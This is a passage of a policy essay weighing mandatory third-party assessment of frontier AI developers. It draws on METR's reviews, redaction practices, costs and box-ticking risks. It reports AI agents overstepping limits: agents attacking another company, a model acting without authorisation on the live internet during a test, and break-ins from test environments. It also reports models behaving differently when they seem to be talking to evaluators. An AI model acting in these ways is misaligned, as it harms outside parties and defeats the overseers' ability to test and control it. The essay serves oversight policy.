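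But participation is uneven. Nine of the 13 companies in the Index were not in METR's pilot. METR may not have asked them all, so this doesn't prove that they refused. Still, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 out of 100 in the Index, and a voluntary scheme can't make an uninterested company take part. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even Anthropic's risk reports don't automatically get outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request one but had not done so for the August edition.

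Voluntary access also affects what assessors write. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this worry influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

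The developer's right to redact can matter even more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and a law would probably allow similar redactions in the public version. But a law could also give a regulator the full text, which a private contract does not.

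Voluntary assessment also makes the most open companies look the worst, at least for a while. OpenAI invited investigators in and got headlines about 700 agents attacking another company, whereas a competitor with a similar incident and no investigators would have got no headlines. If every large developer had to undergo the same assessment, none would suffer for being the only one assessed. This seems the best reason for a legal duty, and it applies even if every developer is well-intentioned.

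### Premise 4: the findings change what developers do

Developers respond to outside findings, but most of the clear examples are changes to documents, which are worthwhile but don't make a model safer by themselves. Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report between 11 February and 3 March 2026, and METR reviewed both versions. METR also expected changes to the risk report that contained the miscounted answer.

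There is some evidence of changes to safeguards. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses this case and the three break-ins from July, and announces changes made over the previous month. Anthropic improved its monitoring, made its test environments more secure, set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and added tests for the behaviour it had missed. The institute's finding probably contributed, but Anthropic had already stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July because of its own search. OpenAI says that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but does not say what it would have done differently without that work.

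None of these findings delayed a release, so a sceptic might conclude that developers accept criticism as long as it does them little harm. The experiment in Gujarat partly supports this suspicion, because the plants that cut their pollution faced a regulator that could close them.

Outside assessment can also have an effect before the assessor finds anything. Anthropic discovered the January break-in because it was preparing transcripts for METR, and the discovery led it to search hundreds of millions more transcripts. A company that expects a well-informed assessor has a reason to check its records first, and a regular legal duty would make such assessments predictable.

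This premise is the least well supported of the four. Outside scrutiny has led developers to correct reports and search harder for problems, and has probably helped to improve some safeguards. It is unclear whether it would stop a company from releasing a profitable model. If the law gives nobody the power to act on an unfavorable report, the company still decides whether to release the model.

### From useful to compulsory

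The premises describe assessments by specialists who had unusual access and, in METR's case, took no payment from the developer. The compliance audits required in Illinois will be different, so METR's discovery of a miscounted survey answer isn't evidence that an Illinois auditor would find such an error, unless the auditor has similar skills and the law gives them similar access.

Companies may also cooperate less when assessment is compulsory. OpenAI's staff made time for the investigators during a very busy period and volunteered more data than the initial plan included. A company that resents a compulsory audit could answer each question literally and offer nothing else. Legal powers to demand records and penalties for misleading answers would partly compensate for this, but they could not make an engineer mention a problem that nobody had asked about.

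The premises therefore give stronger support to requiring the kind of assessment that produced the evidence than to requiring whatever the market sells as an audit. This difference matters when judging the main objections to compulsion.

### Tests too immature to mandate

The 2023 industry paper on tiered rules said that red-teaming had no settled standards, and three years later this was still largely true. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's staff overlook. But it warns that building evaluations that measure what assessors intend is still "notoriously difficult". Assessors also cannot easily predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

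These problems are reasons to choose legal duties carefully. A law that blocks a model because of a test score needs a test that measures the right thing, a realistic idea of how people will use the model and an agreed limit. Without all three, it could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. A law that requires a developer to open its records to an investigator needs much less. For example, METR didn't need a validated benchmark to notice that a missing survey answer didn't mean "no".

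A good test may become unreliable over time. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be talking to. With employees of AI companies, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do so visibly. If an assessor's identity can affect the result, a statute that fixes one test procedure for years would be a mistake. Regulators need to be able to replace tests without new legislation.

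Outside tests can also cause harm. All four of Anthropic's break-ins took place in test environments that an outside partner had built, and in the UK institute's test, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Under compulsory assessment, more organisations, some of them new to the work, would handle more models without safeguards. This is a strong argument for requiring assessors to prove that they can contain a model before they receive one, but a weaker argument against assessment itself, since developers have to run the same dangerous tests themselves.

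### False reassurance

A favourable report could lead people to trust a model more than they should. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a serious hidden fault, and that a compulsory assessment finds four of the faults, which the developers repair. The other six faulty models receive clean reports. If people use the models as before, harm falls by 40%. But if hospitals and banks rely on the models twice as much because of the clean reports, harm rises by 20%, because six faulty models used twice as much do as much damage as twelve did before. Any increase in use above two-thirds would leave total harm higher than it was without the assessment.

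Nobody has measured how much people's reliance on AI models grows after a favourable assessment, but the danger is real because summaries rarely include a careful report's qualifications. METR's March review called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and described several supporting claims as weak. A salesperson might shorten this to "independent experts agreed that the risk is very low".

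Leaving assessment voluntary is hardly better, because developers already publish favourable assessments of their own models and customers rely on them. An outside assessor can at least state the limits of its work, as METR did. A law could further reduce the danger of false assurance by requiring a prominent list of what the assessor did not examine, and by forbidding companies to advertise a compliance audit as proof of safety. A certificate that shows only a pass would be the worst option, since readers could not tell a thorough assessment from a weak one.

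### Cost and delay

Published figures suggest that the fees are modest. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a moderate audit starts at about $1 million. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, or roughly $240,000 at the cost per employee implied by AVERI's budget. That excludes computing, which Anthropic supplied free. Computing can cost more than staff, as it did in the investigation at OpenAI.

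For the smallest company covered by the Illinois law, with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue. Eight such audits would cost the whole industry $8 million a year, less than some of these companies spend on a single training run. An audit also takes the developer's staff time. Fifteen interviews are not many, but staff also have to collect the records, arrange secure access and negotiate redactions.

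Delay could cost far more than fees. If a new model earns $30 million a week, holding it back for four weeks postpones $120 million in revenue, 120 times the price of the audit. A competitor might also use those weeks to win customers permanently. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that makes every release wait for an assessor, particularly when assessors are scarce, but weak against an annual audit, which doesn't delay releases. Starting the assessment during training and giving the assessor a fixed deadline would shorten the wait.

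Delay also has benefits that don't appear in a developer's accounts. If four more weeks of testing prevented one incident like the attack on Hugging Face, people outside the company would get much of the benefit.

### Advantage to incumbents

A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a smaller company. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend 0.17% of it on a $1 million audit, while one with $50 billion would spend only 0.002%. Neither percentage would drive a company out of business, and the revenue threshold exempts smaller developers.

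The largest developers' less visible advantages may matter more. They already have safety frameworks, staff who know how to handle an assessment and working relationships with the few experienced evaluators. A newcomer that crosses the threshold in 2028 might find all of those evaluators booked. The largest developers can also spare people to help write the standards, which may then resemble their own procedures. A regulator could counter these advantages by reserving assessors' time for newcomers and publishing free templates.

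Smaller companies are not always worse at meeting such demands. In the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 out of 100, while the group that includes Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36, even though Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than those three. Disclosing information is cheaper than undergoing an assessment, so these scores are limited evidence of how companies would handle assessments, but they suggest that a company's priorities can matter as much as its size.

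The present system favours incumbents too. A well-known developer can have METR assess its model and gain credibility with customers, while a start-up may not find an evaluator willing to do the same. If a law gave every covered developer access to an assessor, the start-up could earn the same credibility.

### Box-ticking

A legal duty encourages companies to find the cheapest way to comply. They may hire the auditor least likely to look beyond a checklist before signing off. In the EU's platform audits, auditors mostly checked procedures, which shows that this can happen even with large firms and detailed rules.

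Putting assessors inside the company does not necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. He also argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which would make it much larger than METR's team of two and a half.

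The investigation at OpenAI ran longer than planned because the investigators' first report raised questions about how the company had put together the data. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and provided a fuller set. An auditor with a fixed checklist could have stopped after the first visit and truthfully reported that every task was done.

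A law can reproduce some of this by giving assessors the right to follow up on what they find, at the developer's expense and without asking permission to widen the scope. It can also require them to report which requests the developer refused. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. This duty would be harder to reduce to a checklist than a yearly audit, because each investigation would start from an actual incident. It would still depend on the developer noticing the incident, and Anthropic took seven months to notice the January incident.
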